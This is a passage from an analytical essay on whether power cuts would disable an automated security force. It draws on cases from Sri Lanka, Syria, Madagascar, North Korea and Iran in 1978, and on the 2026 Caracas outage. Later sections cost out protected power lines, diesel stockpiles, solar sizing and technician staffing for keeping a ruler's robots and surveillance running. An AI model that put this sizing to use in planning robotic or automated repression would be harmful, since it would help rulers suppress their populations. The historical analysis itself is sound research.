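The protests grew as the power cuts worsened. People protested in the streets in early March after fuel shortages and outages lasting several hours, according to *Food, energy & cost of living protests, 2022*. On 15 March an opposition alliance led tens of thousands to the president's office to demand that Gotabaya Rajapaksa resign, according to Global Voices' *Shortages hit hard in Sri Lanka as citizens protest* (2022). Two elderly men died in fuel queues on 20 March. By mid-April crowds were clashing with security forces outside the ruling family's residences,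 according to Oman Observer's *An angry public wants Sri Lanka's president gone* (2022).

### The shooting at Rambukkana and the president's house

On 18 April fuel prices rose sharply. The next day people in Rambukkana, a town north-east of Colombo, protested about the prices and late petrol deliveries, and the police opened fire. One man died, and 13 civilians and 15 police officers were injured, according to the Human Rights Commission of Sri Lanka's *Interim Report of the Committee of Experts* (2022).

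The commission found that the dead man, Chaminda Lakshan, had posed no threat to the officers. Some of the wounded had been shot from behind, which indicated that police had used force for longer than necessary. Farzan (2022), in *#Rambukkana Shooting*, reported that the commission said it was illegal to order officers to shoot at people who were running away, and wanted the police chief to discipline the senior officer responsible. So police were still able and willing to shoot at a crowd in the ninth week of power cuts, in a town that was short of petrol.

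On 9 July a far larger crowd overran the president's official residence and other government buildings. Rajapaksa fled the country, according to Human Rights Watch's *Sri Lanka*, and resigned within a week. Soldiers and police used tear gas and fired some shots, but they made no sustained attempt to hold the residence by killing people.

The fuel shortage is a poor explanation for this restraint. The government had reserved the remaining fuel for essential services since late June, but the forces guarding the residence were already there and did not need to drive. Two weeks later, with fuel still rationed, soldiers and police cleared the main protest camp in Colombo by force on behalf of a new president.

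It is less clear whether the forces disobeyed. Rajapaksa may never have ordered them to fire on the crowd, or officers may have decided that he was finished and that keeping him in power was not worth a massacre. The Rambukkana inquiry may also have made them more careful. Farzan published the inquiry's findings on excessive force on the evening of 8 July, the day before the crowd took the residence. The timing is suggestive, but there is no direct evidence that the inquiry influenced any officer.

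### Syria: two hours of electricity, and lines that never went off

Syria's shortage had lasted much longer. Al-Attar (2024), in *Syria*, cites the electricity minister's account of the damage after 13 years of war. More than half of the grid was out of action. The power stations received 6.5 million of the 23 million cubic metres of gas they needed each day, and they had 4,500 of the 10,000 tonnes of fuel they needed. Most people had two to four hours of electricity a day. The National (2025) puts the figure at one or two hours in the areas that Bashar al-Assad's government held.

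Some places had power all day because they were on exempt circuits, which Syrians called "golden lines". *Syrians await* (al-Issa, Darwish and Ibrahim) collected accounts from several cities a few months after Assad's fall. The table converts its findings on the last months of his rule into hours per day.

| Place | Hours of electricity a day under Assad |
|---|---|
| Republican Guard housing, Qudsaya and senior officials' districts, Damascus | 24 |
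| Mezzeh, Damascus | 8 |
| Daraa city | 8 |
| Daraa countryside | 5 to 6 |
| Less favoured districts of Damascus | 2 |
| Latakia | 2 |

The figures for Daraa come from the rationing timetable and leave out breakdowns. Residents there also said the old government had favoured the neighbourhoods where officers lived and where the security services had their headquarters.

In Deir Ezzor, in eastern Syria, the opposition outlet DeirEzzor24 reported that ordinary customers at one point got 20 minutes of power after every six hours without it. Iranian-backed militias, the security services and the ruling Baath Party were exempt, and one Revolutionary Guard site west of the city had power around the clock. This is some of the most direct evidence against the third premise, since the government had very little electricity and still kept its security services supplied.

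According to Enab Baladi's *Demands for fair power distribution in Deir Ezzor*, the postal authority's exempt supply also fed more than 200 lines to the homes of officials, army officers, party members and employees close to the authority's director. One resident said a neighbour had asked him for five million Syrian pounds, about ten months of a conscript's pay, for a similar line. A government that powered a police data centre from such a line would have to stop its own staff from selling the electricity to nearby homes.

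Assad depended on Iran for oil. Syria used about 163,000 barrels a day in 2024 and produced about 20,000, according to S&P Global's *Iran's crude exports to Syria halt after rebels seize power* (2024). Iran shipped around 50,000 barrels a day, down from 80,000 the year before. Syrian officials blamed sanctions and a lack of money for the decline, while analysts cited in Al Majalla's *Iran scales back fuel exports to Syria amid strained relations* blamed worsening relations between the two governments.

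### An army that dissolved in twelve days

On 27 November 2024 the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham and its allies attacked government positions west of Aleppo. They entered the city two days later, took Hama on 5 December and reached Damascus on 8 December, after Assad had fled. New Lines Magazine's *The Disintegration of Assad’s Army* puts the attackers at 20,000 to 30,000 and the army at no fewer than 60,000.

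Many units were half empty before the attack. Farhan al-Khouli, a conscript interviewed in Reuters' *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria*, served at an outpost near Idlib that had three soldiers instead of nine, because others had bribed officers to let them go home. He earned $40 a month and sometimes spent all of it on food, since people stole the army's rations before the food reached him. When the offensive began, his commander phoned and told the unit to stand and fight. Khouli put his phone on airplane mode, changed into civilian clothes and walked away, and when he looked back he saw everyone else walking behind him.

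Defection spreads this way when each soldier acts on what he expects the others to do. This case also fits the payroll argument better than anything in Cuba or Iran. But Lebanese soldiers earned about the same and mostly stayed, although they had second jobs and foreign aid and faced no offensive. Khouli's 18 months of compulsory service had become indefinite, and he had already spent 52 days in prison for an earlier desertion.

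The senior ranks also broke up. On 29 November more than 6,000 troops gathered at Kuweires air base, east of Aleppo, to form a new line. New Lines Magazine reports that they scattered because their commander was missing and communications had failed. In SyriaUntold's *Like the Day of Judgment* (2025), a cadet guarding a military college in Homs says the students discovered at about three in the morning that all their senior officers had gone. A militia source in Middle East Forum's *The Northwest Syria Battles and the Local Defence Forces* says one militia commander had arranged with the rebels, through a cousin on their side, not to fight.

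Assad also had less help from his allies. Iranian advisers had run much of the army's command structure, but most had left by the time of the offensive. Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, had withdrawn most of its fighters in October to fight Israel.

Some Syrian soldiers stayed and fought. Syria Revisited's *Those Who Fought and Those Who Fled* uses death notices and videos on pro-government social media to identify which units saw combat. It counts more than 180 soldiers killed around Aleppo in the first four days and more than 130 around Hama in the following five.

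### Whether the Syrian army ran out of fuel

There are reasons to suspect that it did. In late 2022 a fuel shortage took phone masts offline, and the prime minister cut government workers' fuel by 40 per cent, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Steps up Fuel Rationing as Shortages Hit Mobile Network*. A former logistics soldier told Reuters that he had seen officers steal and sell fuel and generators. Soldiers also complained online that a senior officer in the 47th Regiment, one of the first units to collapse, regularly stole their food and fuel allowances. Syria Revisited's *The Slow Collapse of the Syrian Army* lists this among many similar complaints, and says more than 30 men had deserted from that officer's battalion.

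Hundreds of army vehicles also lay abandoned along the roads on 8 December. Some may have run out of fuel. Others were burnt or wrecked, and it is unclear from the accounts why their crews left the rest. The army had already lost many vehicles to theft and lack of maintenance. A colonel in EMEA Tribune's *The implosion of Assad’s army* said that his unit had 50 armoured vehicles on its inventory but none that worked.

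The movements of the units that did fight are strong evidence against a general fuel shortage. A regiment of the 25th Division, based north of Aleppo, was in combat by the first afternoon. Tanks and other armoured vehicles reached the city's western edge on the second evening. From 1 December a brigade of the 4th Division brought infantry and heavy rocket launchers to Hama, about 200 kilometres north of Damascus. People in Damascus had filmed some of its convoys leaving. A helicopter pilot told SyriaUntold about ferrying commanders out of Aleppo, and the air force moved its working aircraft to the coast. A conscript in Syria Revisited's *A Conscript's View of the Battle* recalled that planes bombed "until the last moment of the regime".

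Syria still had oil as well. A tanker had delivered a million barrels of Iranian crude by 2 December. Its two refineries were processing about 70,000 barrels a day, so that cargo could keep them running for about two weeks, longer than the whole offensive lasted. The director of the Baniyas refinery says in The New Arab's *Syria's oil refineries Baniyas and Homs remain idle amid fuel crisis* (2024) that it produced its last petrol just after Assad fell. The next tanker turned back on 7 December, when most of the army had already gone.

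The army would have needed only a small part of this. At the rate estimated earlier for police and soldiers, 60,000 troops would burn about 135,000 litres a day, or 850 barrels, just over 1 per cent of what the refineries were processing. An army at war burns far more than a police force on patrol, but even ten times that amount would have been about an eighth of what the refineries processed.

None of the soldiers, officers or militiamen in these accounts says a unit failed to move because it lacked fuel. They talk about missing commanders, contradictory orders, hunger and drones, and the militia source adds that no ammunition was reaching the front. Most of them had deserted, surrendered or lost, so they had reason to look for an excuse, and a lack of fuel would have been a good one. Fuel theft probably helped ruin the army over several years and may have stranded some units, but it does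 not seem to have determined where the army could go in its last twelve days.

### Madagascar: from power cuts to a military government

The Malagasy movement took its name, "Leo Délestage" (roughly "fed up with load shedding"), from the power cuts. For years, outages in the cities had lasted hours or days at a time, but most people kept quiet for fear of arrest or reprisals, according to Global Voices' *Madagascar’s Gen Z-led revolt against power outages and water supply cuts* (2025). Protesters told the American broadcaster NPR that they had paid for water for six years without getting any from their taps (Michigan Public, 2025).

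On 25 September 2025 young people began to demonstrate in the capital, Antananarivo. The government tried to ban the protests, and its forces used tear gas, rubber bullets and batons. The charity Money for Madagascar (2025) cites a United Nations count of 22 deaths in the first few days. President Andry Rajoelina dismissed his prime minister, but this did not satisfy the protesters, who by then were also demanding action on corruption and poverty. They soon demanded Rajoelina's resignation.

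On 11 October CAPSAT, an army unit based on the outskirts of the capital, sided with the demonstrators. Its soldiers had refused orders to fire on them, according to le Grange's *Madagascar* (2025). The gendarmerie, a military police force, also broke ranks and admitted to excesses. CAPSAT had helped Rajoelina take power in 2009, as Reuters' *Embattled Madagascar president to address nation after coup warning* (2025) noted, so he had particular reason to worry about it. He almost certainly left the country on the 12th. The army announced on the 14th that it had taken control, and CAPSAT's colonel, Michael Randrianirina, became interim president on the 17th.

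These reports give no sign that the security forces were short of fuel, ammunition or transport. The forces dispersed crowds for more than two weeks, and the government fell when one unit refused to continue. Madagascar had not defaulted, so it provides little evidence for or against the first premise. It is the best of the three cases for studying obedience, because soldiers refused an order to shoot.

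Power cuts helped Madagascar's new rulers take over, but it is unclear how far they have reduced the cuts. ADF's *Madagascar Faces Uncertain Future Under Military Rule* (2026) reports that the celebrations gave way to a more sober mood, and quotes two researchers who think many coups aim to contain revolutionary demands rather than meet them.

Syria's new government ended the golden lines in Damascus and shared electricity more evenly, so supply in Mezzeh fell from eight hours a day to three or four while some poorer districts gained. By November 2025, the areas Assad had held were getting eight to ten hours a day. The government then raised electricity prices sharply in a country where the average salary is about $60 a month, and small protests followed.

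### Why some power cuts bring people onto the streets

Shortages do not always produce uprisings, as Syria's years of power cuts under Assad show. A simple explanation is that people react more to sudden losses than to lasting hardship. In Sri Lanka, power cuts grew from two hours to 13 in under six weeks. The Sri Lankan analyst Bhavani Fonseka said at the time that the crisis had shocked the middle class, which had never known such hardship. Syrians had lived with a few hours of electricity a day for years, and many had also seen what the army did to towns that rebelled.

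Madagascar does not fit this explanation well, because its power cuts had given people with different complaints something in common for years without causing a revolt. The difference in September 2025 was that young people called for protests on social media and enough others joined. Gavin, in *Protests Arrive in Madagascar*, attributes the protests to poverty, inequality and poor public services in general.

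Outages can therefore threaten a ruler even if his own forces never lose electricity, because they give people a reason to gather. Automation would not remove this danger. A government that kept its robots charged while homes were dark might well increase it, though it could also frighten people into staying indoors, as Malagasy governments had for years. Cuba's government survived more than 1,300 protests in a single month of 2026, so even very frequent protests do not necessarily bring down a government.

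### If the forces had been machines

Machines could have saved these rulers only if they had power, received an order to attack and were strong enough to carry it out.

In Sri Lanka, the imagined machine-based force would have had enough power. Scaled up to 22 million people, it needs about 62 MW, less than a tenth of the grid's shortfall in February. Street surveillance would have had gaps. If a mast's battery lasts six hours and takes 12 to recharge, as at the weaker end of MTN's range in South Africa, 13 hours of cuts a day would leave the mast off for seven and a half hours a day. But the crowd on 9 July was going to a few well-known buildings, and its plans were public. Fifty robots at the president's residence could have charged from a single generator of about 35 kW, which burns a few hundred litres of diesel a day.

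Robots could have kept Rajapaksa in office that day if he wanted a massacre and his officers refused to carry it out. If he held back because he did not want a massacre, he would not have ordered robots to commit one either. Even with robots, he would have had no dollars for fuel, food or medicine, and the crowd would have had good reason to return.

Madagascar offers the strongest support for the idea that machines would save a ruler, because soldiers there refused to fire and machines that obeyed Rajoelina would not have refused. But its grid is very small, which makes electricity a more serious obstacle than in Sri Lanka. Scaled to about 32 million people, the machine-based force would need 91 MW, probably a substantial share of a public supply of a few hundred megawatts. A force that covered only the capital and its surroundings, where perhaps four million people live, would need about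 11 MW. Rajoelina's government could have supplied that much by cutting off other customers.

CAPSAT, the unit that changed sides in Madagascar, is by its full name the corps for personnel administration and for administrative and technical services, according to *2025 Malagasy coup d'état*. An automated force would need fewer riflemen, but it would still need people to do administrative and technical work, and they could change sides too.

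The Syrian case is harder to judge because Assad's army faced armed attackers who had their own drones. Syria would have had enough electricity for a machine-based police force. An official said in early 2025 that two power ships totalling 800 MW would increase the country's supply by half, which implies it was producing about 1,600 MW. A force for 24 million people would need 68 MW, about 4 per cent of that, and the golden lines already reached the most important sites.

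Keeping robots charged at the front would have been harder. The army abandoned more than 60 kilometres of line west of Aleppo. If robots like Boston Dynamics' Spot can work only within a kilometre or two of a charger, that line would have needed some 15 to 30 charging sites, each with a generator, within reach of rebel drones. The army would also have needed people to deliver the diesel without stealing it. If diesel sold for a dollar a litre, a conscript could have doubled his monthly pay by selling 40 litres, enough to run a 35 kW charging site for three or four hours. Some Syrian soldiers fought even when theft left them hungry, but robots would have stopped working if the diesel for their chargers had been stolen.

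The army's radar is the closest thing to a test. Brigadier General Hussein, who commanded an air defence battalion near Damascus, told SyriaUntold that he watched the units on his screen disappear one by one as the rebels advanced. Some crews had disabled their equipment to keep it from the enemy, and others "left it running and fled". A power failure didn't stop the equipment in either case. The sets left running were of no use because the officers who should have used the information had gone. A more automated system might have carried on without them, but it would have needed orders from a command that was no longer answering the phone.

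A power shortage would probably not have disabled a government's machines in Colombo or Antananarivo. In Syria, theft and enemy drones would have threatened the machines more than problems with the national grid. In Sri Lanka and Madagascar, where crowds brought down the ruler, blackouts would therefore have given people little protection against a president with obedient machines.

### The governments that did not fall

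Choosing only governments that fell distorts this comparison. A ruler can hardly lose power to protesters or rebels unless his forces fail him somehow, so these cases were almost certain to show soldiers standing aside or running away. Lack of fuel does not appear to have been the main reason in any of them, which is more informative because the choice of cases did not guarantee it.

These three cases cannot rule out that fuel shortages have disabled security forces elsewhere. If that happened in half of all the governments that fall during a power shortage, three falls picked at random would still include no example one time in eight. If it happened in one fall in five, they would include no example about half the time. These three are not a random sample either, since they are recent and attracted many reporters. If a poor country's army was stranded without diesel 30 years ago, there might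 be far less record of it.

These cases also can't be used to estimate how often shortages bring governments down. Shortages did not do so in Venezuela, Cuba or Iran. A better test would list every country that had, say, eight hours of power cuts a day for a month, whether or not its government fell, and record whether the police and army had fuel, whether anyone ordered them to shoot, and whether they obeyed. Nobody appears to have compiled such a list.

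## How a government could keep its machines supplied, and who could cut them off

A ruler who planned to rely on machines could build a protected power supply years before a crisis, while the treasury still had dollars. The cost estimates here are for the imagined country of ten million people, whose cameras, phone network, data centre, robots and drones need about 28 MW. The estimates use round prices close to those of 2025 and 2026, and could easily be a third too high or too low for a particular country.

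### Protected lines and private power plants

The cheapest method is to keep power on in chosen lines while cutting it to others. If new overhead lines cost $30,000 a kilometre, connecting 100 police stations and robot depots to their nearest substations, each three kilometres away, would cost about $9 million. The lines need little upkeep, but they carry no power when the grid collapses. Employees may sell connections to these lines, as they did in Deir Ezzor, and engineers in the grid's control room can switch off a protected line as easily as any other.

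A private power plant could run the data centre and the core of the phone network without the grid. Together they need about 12 MW. Fifteen megawatts of diesel generators would cover that with some in reserve, and would cost about $6 million at $400 per kilowatt. A country with its own gas could run a gas plant more cheaply, although by 2025 buyers were waiting years for large turbines, partly because AI companies wanted them for data centres.

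The plant would supply only the sites connected to it by private cables. A data centre next door is easy to connect, but reaching 3,000 phone masts and 50,000 cameras would require a second distribution network across the country. More than half of the force's electricity use would therefore still depend on the public grid or on equipment at each site.

### Ninety days of diesel

With the grid completely down, the machines would burn about 320,000 litres of diesel a day. A 90-day stock would be 29 million litres, enough to fill 960 road tankers. It would cost about $36 million at Lebanon's August 2026 price of $1,500 a tonne, or $16 million at the $680 a tonne that the Lebanese utility had budgeted for that year.

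If the grid still worked for half of each day, the same stock would last about six months. But diesel begins to degrade after six months to a year unless it is treated, so the government would have to keep using and replacing it. With no grid power, the stock would last 63 days if thieves took 30 per cent, the upper figure that African tower companies gave. Drivers would also still have to take the fuel from a few large depots to the masts.

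### Solar panels for a camera and for a data centre

Solar panels need no fuel deliveries. The panel wattage a site needs is its daily electricity use in watt-hours, divided by the hours of full sun and by the share of power left after losses. A 10-watt camera running all day and night uses 240 watt-hours. With five hours of full sun a day and 30 per cent losses, it needs 240 ÷ (5 × 0.7), or about 70 watts of panel. To keep running through three days without sun, it also needs about 0.7 kWh of usable battery capacity.

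A panel of that size only just covers the camera's daily use, so refilling the battery after three dark days would take months. A 140-watt panel would refill it in about three sunny days and add perhaps $35 to the cost.

By the same calculation, a 10 MW data centre needs about 70 MW of panels, covering roughly a square kilometre. The panels produce little or nothing for about 14 hours a day, so the data centre also needs 140 MWh of battery storage to run through a single night.

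| Site | Daily use | Panels | Usable battery | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 W camera | 0.24 kWh | 70 W | 0.7 kWh, for three days | $300 |
| 5 kW phone mast | 120 kWh | 34 kW | 70 kWh, for one night | $48,000 |
| 10 MW data centre | 240 MWh | 70 MW | 140 MWh, for one night | $67 million |

The costs in the table are based on assumed prices of $700 per kW of panels and $125 per kWh of storage for the data centre, and $1,000 per kW and $200 per kWh for a mast. The camera's price includes a mounting and a locked box.

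Cameras are the easiest equipment to protect this way. Supplying all 50,000 with the larger panels would cost about $17 million. A camera that needs 16.5 watts would require a panel and battery about two-thirds larger. Every switch or radio that carries the footage would also need its own power source.

The masts would cost about $144 million, or $58 million for the 1,200 in cities. Many urban masts have no room for 34 kW of panels, which take up at least 170 square metres. Cuba's kits for ordinary masts have only 5 to 7 kW. Panels and batteries at thousands of unguarded sites would also attract thieves, as they did in Cuba and South Africa.

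Bad weather is the main difficulty in running the data centre on solar power. Three dark days would require 720 MWh of storage, at about $90 million, whereas diesel generators could cover the same days with two or three tankers of fuel a day. A sensible government would buy both panels and generators, and run fewer computers at night. The centre's 5,000 AI chips would cost more than its electricity, at $30,000 each or $150 million in total.

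Solar power for the cameras, masts and data centre would cost about $228 million. That is a little less than two years' pay for the imagined country's 40,000 police and soldiers, who earn $250 a month each, or $120 million a year in total. A government already in default could hardly borrow that much. But Lebanese households bought about 1,000 MW of panels during their country's crisis, so a state that started buying before it defaulted could probably afford the equipment.

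### Computing in another country

A government could avoid powering a data centre by renting computers from an ally or a foreign company. At $2 an hour for each chip, 5,000 chips would cost $88 million a year. That is nearly three times the cost of running the government's own centre on diesel at the August 2026 price, and two years of rent would cost more than buying the chips. Like wages, rent is due every month, but it has to be paid in foreign currency, so inflation at home would not reduce its real cost.

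The foreign computers would keep running through a blackout at home, but the cameras and the cables to the border would still need power. If each camera sent two megabits of video a second, 50,000 of them would need a connection of 100 gigabits a second. Sending only faces and number plates would need far less capacity. A ruler who shut down the internet, as Iran's did in January 2026, would have to keep that connection open.

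A company that owns the computers a government uses can also cut off its access. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The intelligence unit had reportedly moved the data by then. A government with money and other suppliers can move its records, but a bankrupt one under sanctions might have nowhere to put them.

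### North Korea after three decades of shortage

North Korea has been short of electricity since the early 1990s, when it lost cheap Soviet oil. South Korean estimates put its output in recent years at around 25 billion kWh a year, slightly less than in 1990. That is an average of about 2,850 MW for some 26 million people. The imagined machine-based force, scaled to that population, would need 74 MW, or 2.6 per cent of that average.

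People with contacts inside the country describe separate power lines for military units, arms factories, and party and security offices. Some households reportedly bribe officials to connect them to these lines. These accounts are hard to check and do not show how many hours of power each office gets. But the government has kept its army, police and informers working through a famine and more than thirty years of power cuts, so priority supply can evidently last much longer than any of the crises described so far.

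North Korea's oil supply has been tight too. Since late 2017 the United Nations has capped the country's imports at 500,000 barrels of refined products and 4 million barrels of crude a year, which together come to about 12,300 barrels a day. The imagined human force would need about 1,500 barrels a day for a population the size of North Korea's. The country's army is much larger than that force, and the country has repeatedly imported more than the cap allows.

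Electricity shortages seem to have limited North Korea's digital surveillance more than its human forces. In a 2024 study for the website 38 North, Natalia Slavney and Martyn Williams described cameras spreading through schools, workplaces and other public places, but considered poor electricity supply and weak network connections an obstacle to a wider system. Neighbourhood units, in which one resident reports on a few dozen households, still do much of the watching.

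Some North Korean surveillance runs on electricity that citizens provide. A smartphone smuggled out of the country, which the BBC examined in 2025, took a screenshot every five minutes and stored it where the owner could not open it. The owner charges the phone, often from a small solar panel at home. An inspector has to look at the pictures later, but the system needs no data centre or working phone mast.

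North Korea's experience suggests that a poor regime can keep its security bodies supplied almost indefinitely. But after three decades, North Korea still has not replaced the people in those bodies with machines. Sanctions, a lack of money and a preference for informers could explain this just as well as a shortage of electricity.

### The Iranian oil strikes

Iranian oil workers cut off the shah's fuel during the last months of his rule. According to Jafari's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*, the oil industry employed about 81,000 people, or 2.3 per cent of the country's 3.54 million workers. With subcontractors' staff, the total was about 159,000, or 4.5 per cent. Tens of thousands of oil workers struck, and Jafari (2014) argues in *Reasons to Revolt* that they knew how much power they had to disrupt the state.

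The government first tried to end the strike with force and money. On 31 October 1978, troops occupied the main oil wells and refineries (Jafari, 2018, *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran*). Over the following weeks, the authorities arrested about 200 strike leaders, evicted some workers from company houses and raised wages. Most strikers had returned to work by 19 November.

The army also tried to replace the strikers, with poor results. It brought in retired workers and navy technicians, some of whom did not know which way the oil should flow through the pipes. The strikers reported in their bulletin that the navy's men had badly damaged turbines. They had reason to exaggerate, but Jafari gives an estimate of $3 million in damage at the Aghajari oil field.

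The strike resumed on 2 December, this time to remove the shah. Production fell from just under 6 million barrels a day to below 1 million by the middle of the month. The government threatened mass dismissals and got production up to 2.2 million barrels on 17 December, but more than 6,000 workers resigned in protest that month. By 30 December production was down to 250,000 barrels a day.

A small group of strikers could stop production even where others had returned to work. On 16 December some of the workers who ran the processing units at the Abadan refinery started a shift, but production stopped because their unit needed maintenance and the maintenance workers were still on strike.

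Higher pay did not keep Abadan's refinery workers on the job. They had received a 25 per cent raise in March 1978, then a further 10 per cent and a bonus after the October strike began. Many were still drawing wages while on strike. They wanted an end to martial law and the release of political prisoners, so technicians can stop work for political reasons even when a ruler pays them on time.

Foreign workers were no more dependable. About 2,000 worked in Iran's oil industry in 1978, and many sent their families away as the strikes spread. After gunmen killed the American head of the main oil services company on 23 December, airlines flew about 1,200 foreigners from Abadan to Bahrain. Jafari writes that the little production they had kept going then stopped.

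### Whether the shah's army could still move

Jafari writes in both accounts that the strikes left the military short of fuel. At an emergency meeting on 26 December, the national oil company's representative reported "no or negligible amounts of fuel" in the country, and officials decided that rationing was impossible. But the same day, workers at the Tehran refinery complained that its products were going to the homes of soldiers, police and the secret police while ordinary people queued. Each side was trying to blame the other for the shortage.

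The army could still use lethal force. On 27 December, troops in Tehran fired on a funeral procession for a young professor and, by Jafari's account, killed more than 200 people. Neither account mentions a unit that stayed in its barracks for lack of fuel.

A small amount of refining could also have supplied a force on police duties. On 26 December the authorities got 500 mostly retired workers to restart one unit of the Tehran refinery, and that unit processed 17,000 barrels a day. For Iran's population of about 36 million, the imagined human force would have needed roughly 2,000 barrels a day. If only half of the unit's output was petrol and diesel, that would still have been about four times what the force needed. An army with tanks and aircraft needs more, but the strike probably damaged the shah's finances and his officers' confidence more than his soldiers' ability to reach a demonstration.

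The opposition then took over the supply. At the end of December Ayatollah Khomeini, the revolution's leader, set up a committee to persuade strikers to produce fuel for Iranian homes. The workers in the south agreed, but said they would stop again if the government broke the terms. Local committees that distributed heating fuel later became part of the new regime, according to Weekly Worker's *centrality of class independence*. By late January Khomeini's committee oversaw almost the whole oil industry and issued export permits, while the old government was still formally in office.

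The final strike began on 2 December and officially ended 77 days later, on 17 February, six days after an insurrection brought down the monarchy. A 90-day stock of diesel could have kept robots moving throughout the strike, but it could not have replaced the country's lost oil income. Each million barrels that Iran failed to sell cost the government about $12.5 million, so by the end of December it was losing around $70 million a day.

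### Who turned off the lights in Tehran

The effects of the power workers' action in Tehran during the revolution are hard to separate from those of the oil strike, though accounts often say that the workers blacked out the city. A general quoted in The Militant, an American socialist newspaper, said that the power went off for a couple of hours every night from about 8.30, and blamed the opposition. A reporter for a British newspaper, writing for the Washington Institute, recalled that the cuts lasted from evening until the early hours, and attributed them to a lack of fuel for power stations.

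The reporter's account is supported by a December 1978 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, in which Iran's energy ministry said that two power stations in Tehran's suburbs had closed for lack of fuel. The regular evening timing of the blackouts does not rule out a fuel shortage, because demand peaks then and a utility short of fuel might well cut power at those hours.

Some electricity workers did strike. Jafari reports that in November clerics in Ahwaz, in the oil-producing south-west, declared solidarity with strikers at the water and electricity company, but this does not show who operated the switches in Tehran. Both explanations may be right. The capital could have lost power even if every electricity worker had kept working, because the oil workers had stopped the fuel supply.

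### The power cut in Caracas on 3 January 2026

A foreign army can cut off a ruler's electricity much faster than strikers can. Parts of Caracas lost power during the American raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said afterwards that the city's lights were "largely turned off due to a certain expertise that we have". In Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026), former officials said the outage looked like a military cyber operation. American officials told The New York Times that cyberattacks had cut the power and disrupted air-defence radars, according to SecurityWeek.

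There is better public evidence of a physical attack than of a cyberattack. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos and photographs of damage at three or more substations, including large bullet holes, wrecked equipment and leaking oil. Airwars published the exact locations of the strikes and a ministry statement listing power lines out of service. Engineers and military specialists who saw the images told CyberScoop that this damage alone could explain the outages. The Pentagon had not yet confirmed that a cyberattack caused the outages.

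The outages were also smaller than Trump implied. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer whose team works in the country, said there was never a widespread blackout and that the affected areas lost power for a couple of hours. She would have expected a purely digital attack to cut power for only a few minutes, but very few places had outages that short.

None of this rules out a cyberattack. Hackers may have cut the power first and aircraft may then have hit the substations to slow repairs, or hackers may have spent months studying the grid to choose the targets. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the cyber operation's contribution remains fundamentally unclear.

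One of the damaged substations was at Fuerte Tiuna, a military base. Reserving electricity for a base protects it from rationing, but its substation is still an easy target for a foreign air force. Batteries and generators at each site would have kept cameras and robots running for a couple of hours, but an attacker could have bombed the data centre or jammed the robots' radios. Protesters have no such weapons, so what happened in Caracas is weak evidence of what an uprising could do.

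### How many people the machines would depend on

The imagined force would still need technicians and drivers, who could also refuse orders. The staffing numbers below are guesses, based on masts that run on diesel.

| Work | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel deliveries to masts | 300 a day, five per driver, plus relief drivers | 90 |
| Mast repairs | One technician for 30 masts | 100 |
| Camera repairs | One visit a year to each camera, by pairs making three visits a day | 130 |
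| Robot and drone repairs | One mechanic for 25 robots or 40 drones | 250 |
| Data centre and phone network core | Engineers and administrators on all shifts | 200 |
| Private power plant | Operators and mechanics on all shifts | 60 |
| **Total** | | **830** |

That is about 2 per cent of the 40,000 police and soldiers in the human force. The ruler could pay each of these people $2,000 a month, eight times an officer's assumed wage. This would cost about $20 million a year, a sixth of the human force's payroll. The total would be far higher if the robots needed 5,000 remote operators, or if every mast needed guards around the clock, which would take 9,000 people. It also leaves out the staff of the ports, refineries and national grid.

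A force of 830 is easier to pay and watch than one of 40,000, but its members are harder to replace. The shah's government had many technicians in its navy and still couldn't run its oil fields properly. If half of the robot mechanics left, conscripts with a week's training could probably change batteries but not repair motor controllers.

If the workers who keep the machines running refused to work, the effect would usually be slower than when soldiers refuse to shoot. When CAPSAT's soldiers refused in Madagascar, the ruler lost their protection at once, but when a camera technician stays at home, the cameras go on working until they break. Drivers who deliver diesel have more power, because a mast that relies on it may need a delivery every ten days, though a mast with enough solar panels and batteries needs none. Most of these workers could do little harm by staying at home in a crisis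 as short as the last twelve days of Assad's rule in Syria, but they would matter much more in a conflict as long as Iran's.

System administrators are the exception. Perhaps twenty people would hold the passwords to the computers that direct the robots and collect the cameras' footage. Any one of them might be able to shut down much of the force in minutes, without waiting for thousands of others to join in. A ruler could split the access so that no one could do this alone, or give it to relatives, but either measure would make an honest mistake harder to fix quickly.

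Technicians would probably defect less readily than soldiers. They do not have to look at the people they are helping to hurt, and a mechanic who repairs a robot can tell himself that someone else decides how it is used. But Iran's oil workers gave up good jobs for a political cause even though no one had asked them to shoot anyone. They had large workplaces where they could meet and elect committees. A few hundred technicians scattered among depots, with AI reading their messages, would find it much harder to organize.

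Dependence on foreign suppliers is harder to remove. China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries, and very few companies can make advanced AI chips. A country can stockpile panels, which last for decades, but it will need new chips, robot parts and software updates within a few years. Suppliers can sometimes disable equipment they have already delivered. In 2022 a dealer in Ukraine remotely locked farm machinery that Russian troops had taken from Melitopol.

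A foreign government that can cut off supplies has different motives from a soldier facing a crowd. It may not care how the ruler treats his people, and may prefer a client who cannot survive without its help. Iran reduced its oil shipments to Assad, and the United States stopped most oil shipments to Cuba, each for its own reasons. A ruler who automated repression would therefore need to satisfy fewer people at home, but might have to accept whatever terms a supplier set.

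More capable AI could also reduce the number of technicians needed. If robots like those Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar have in mind existed, they could repair cameras and drive fuel trucks, and most of the 830 jobs could go. That could include the administrators' jobs if the ruler trusted an AI system with the passwords. The ruler would still have to import whatever chips and diesel the country could not make.
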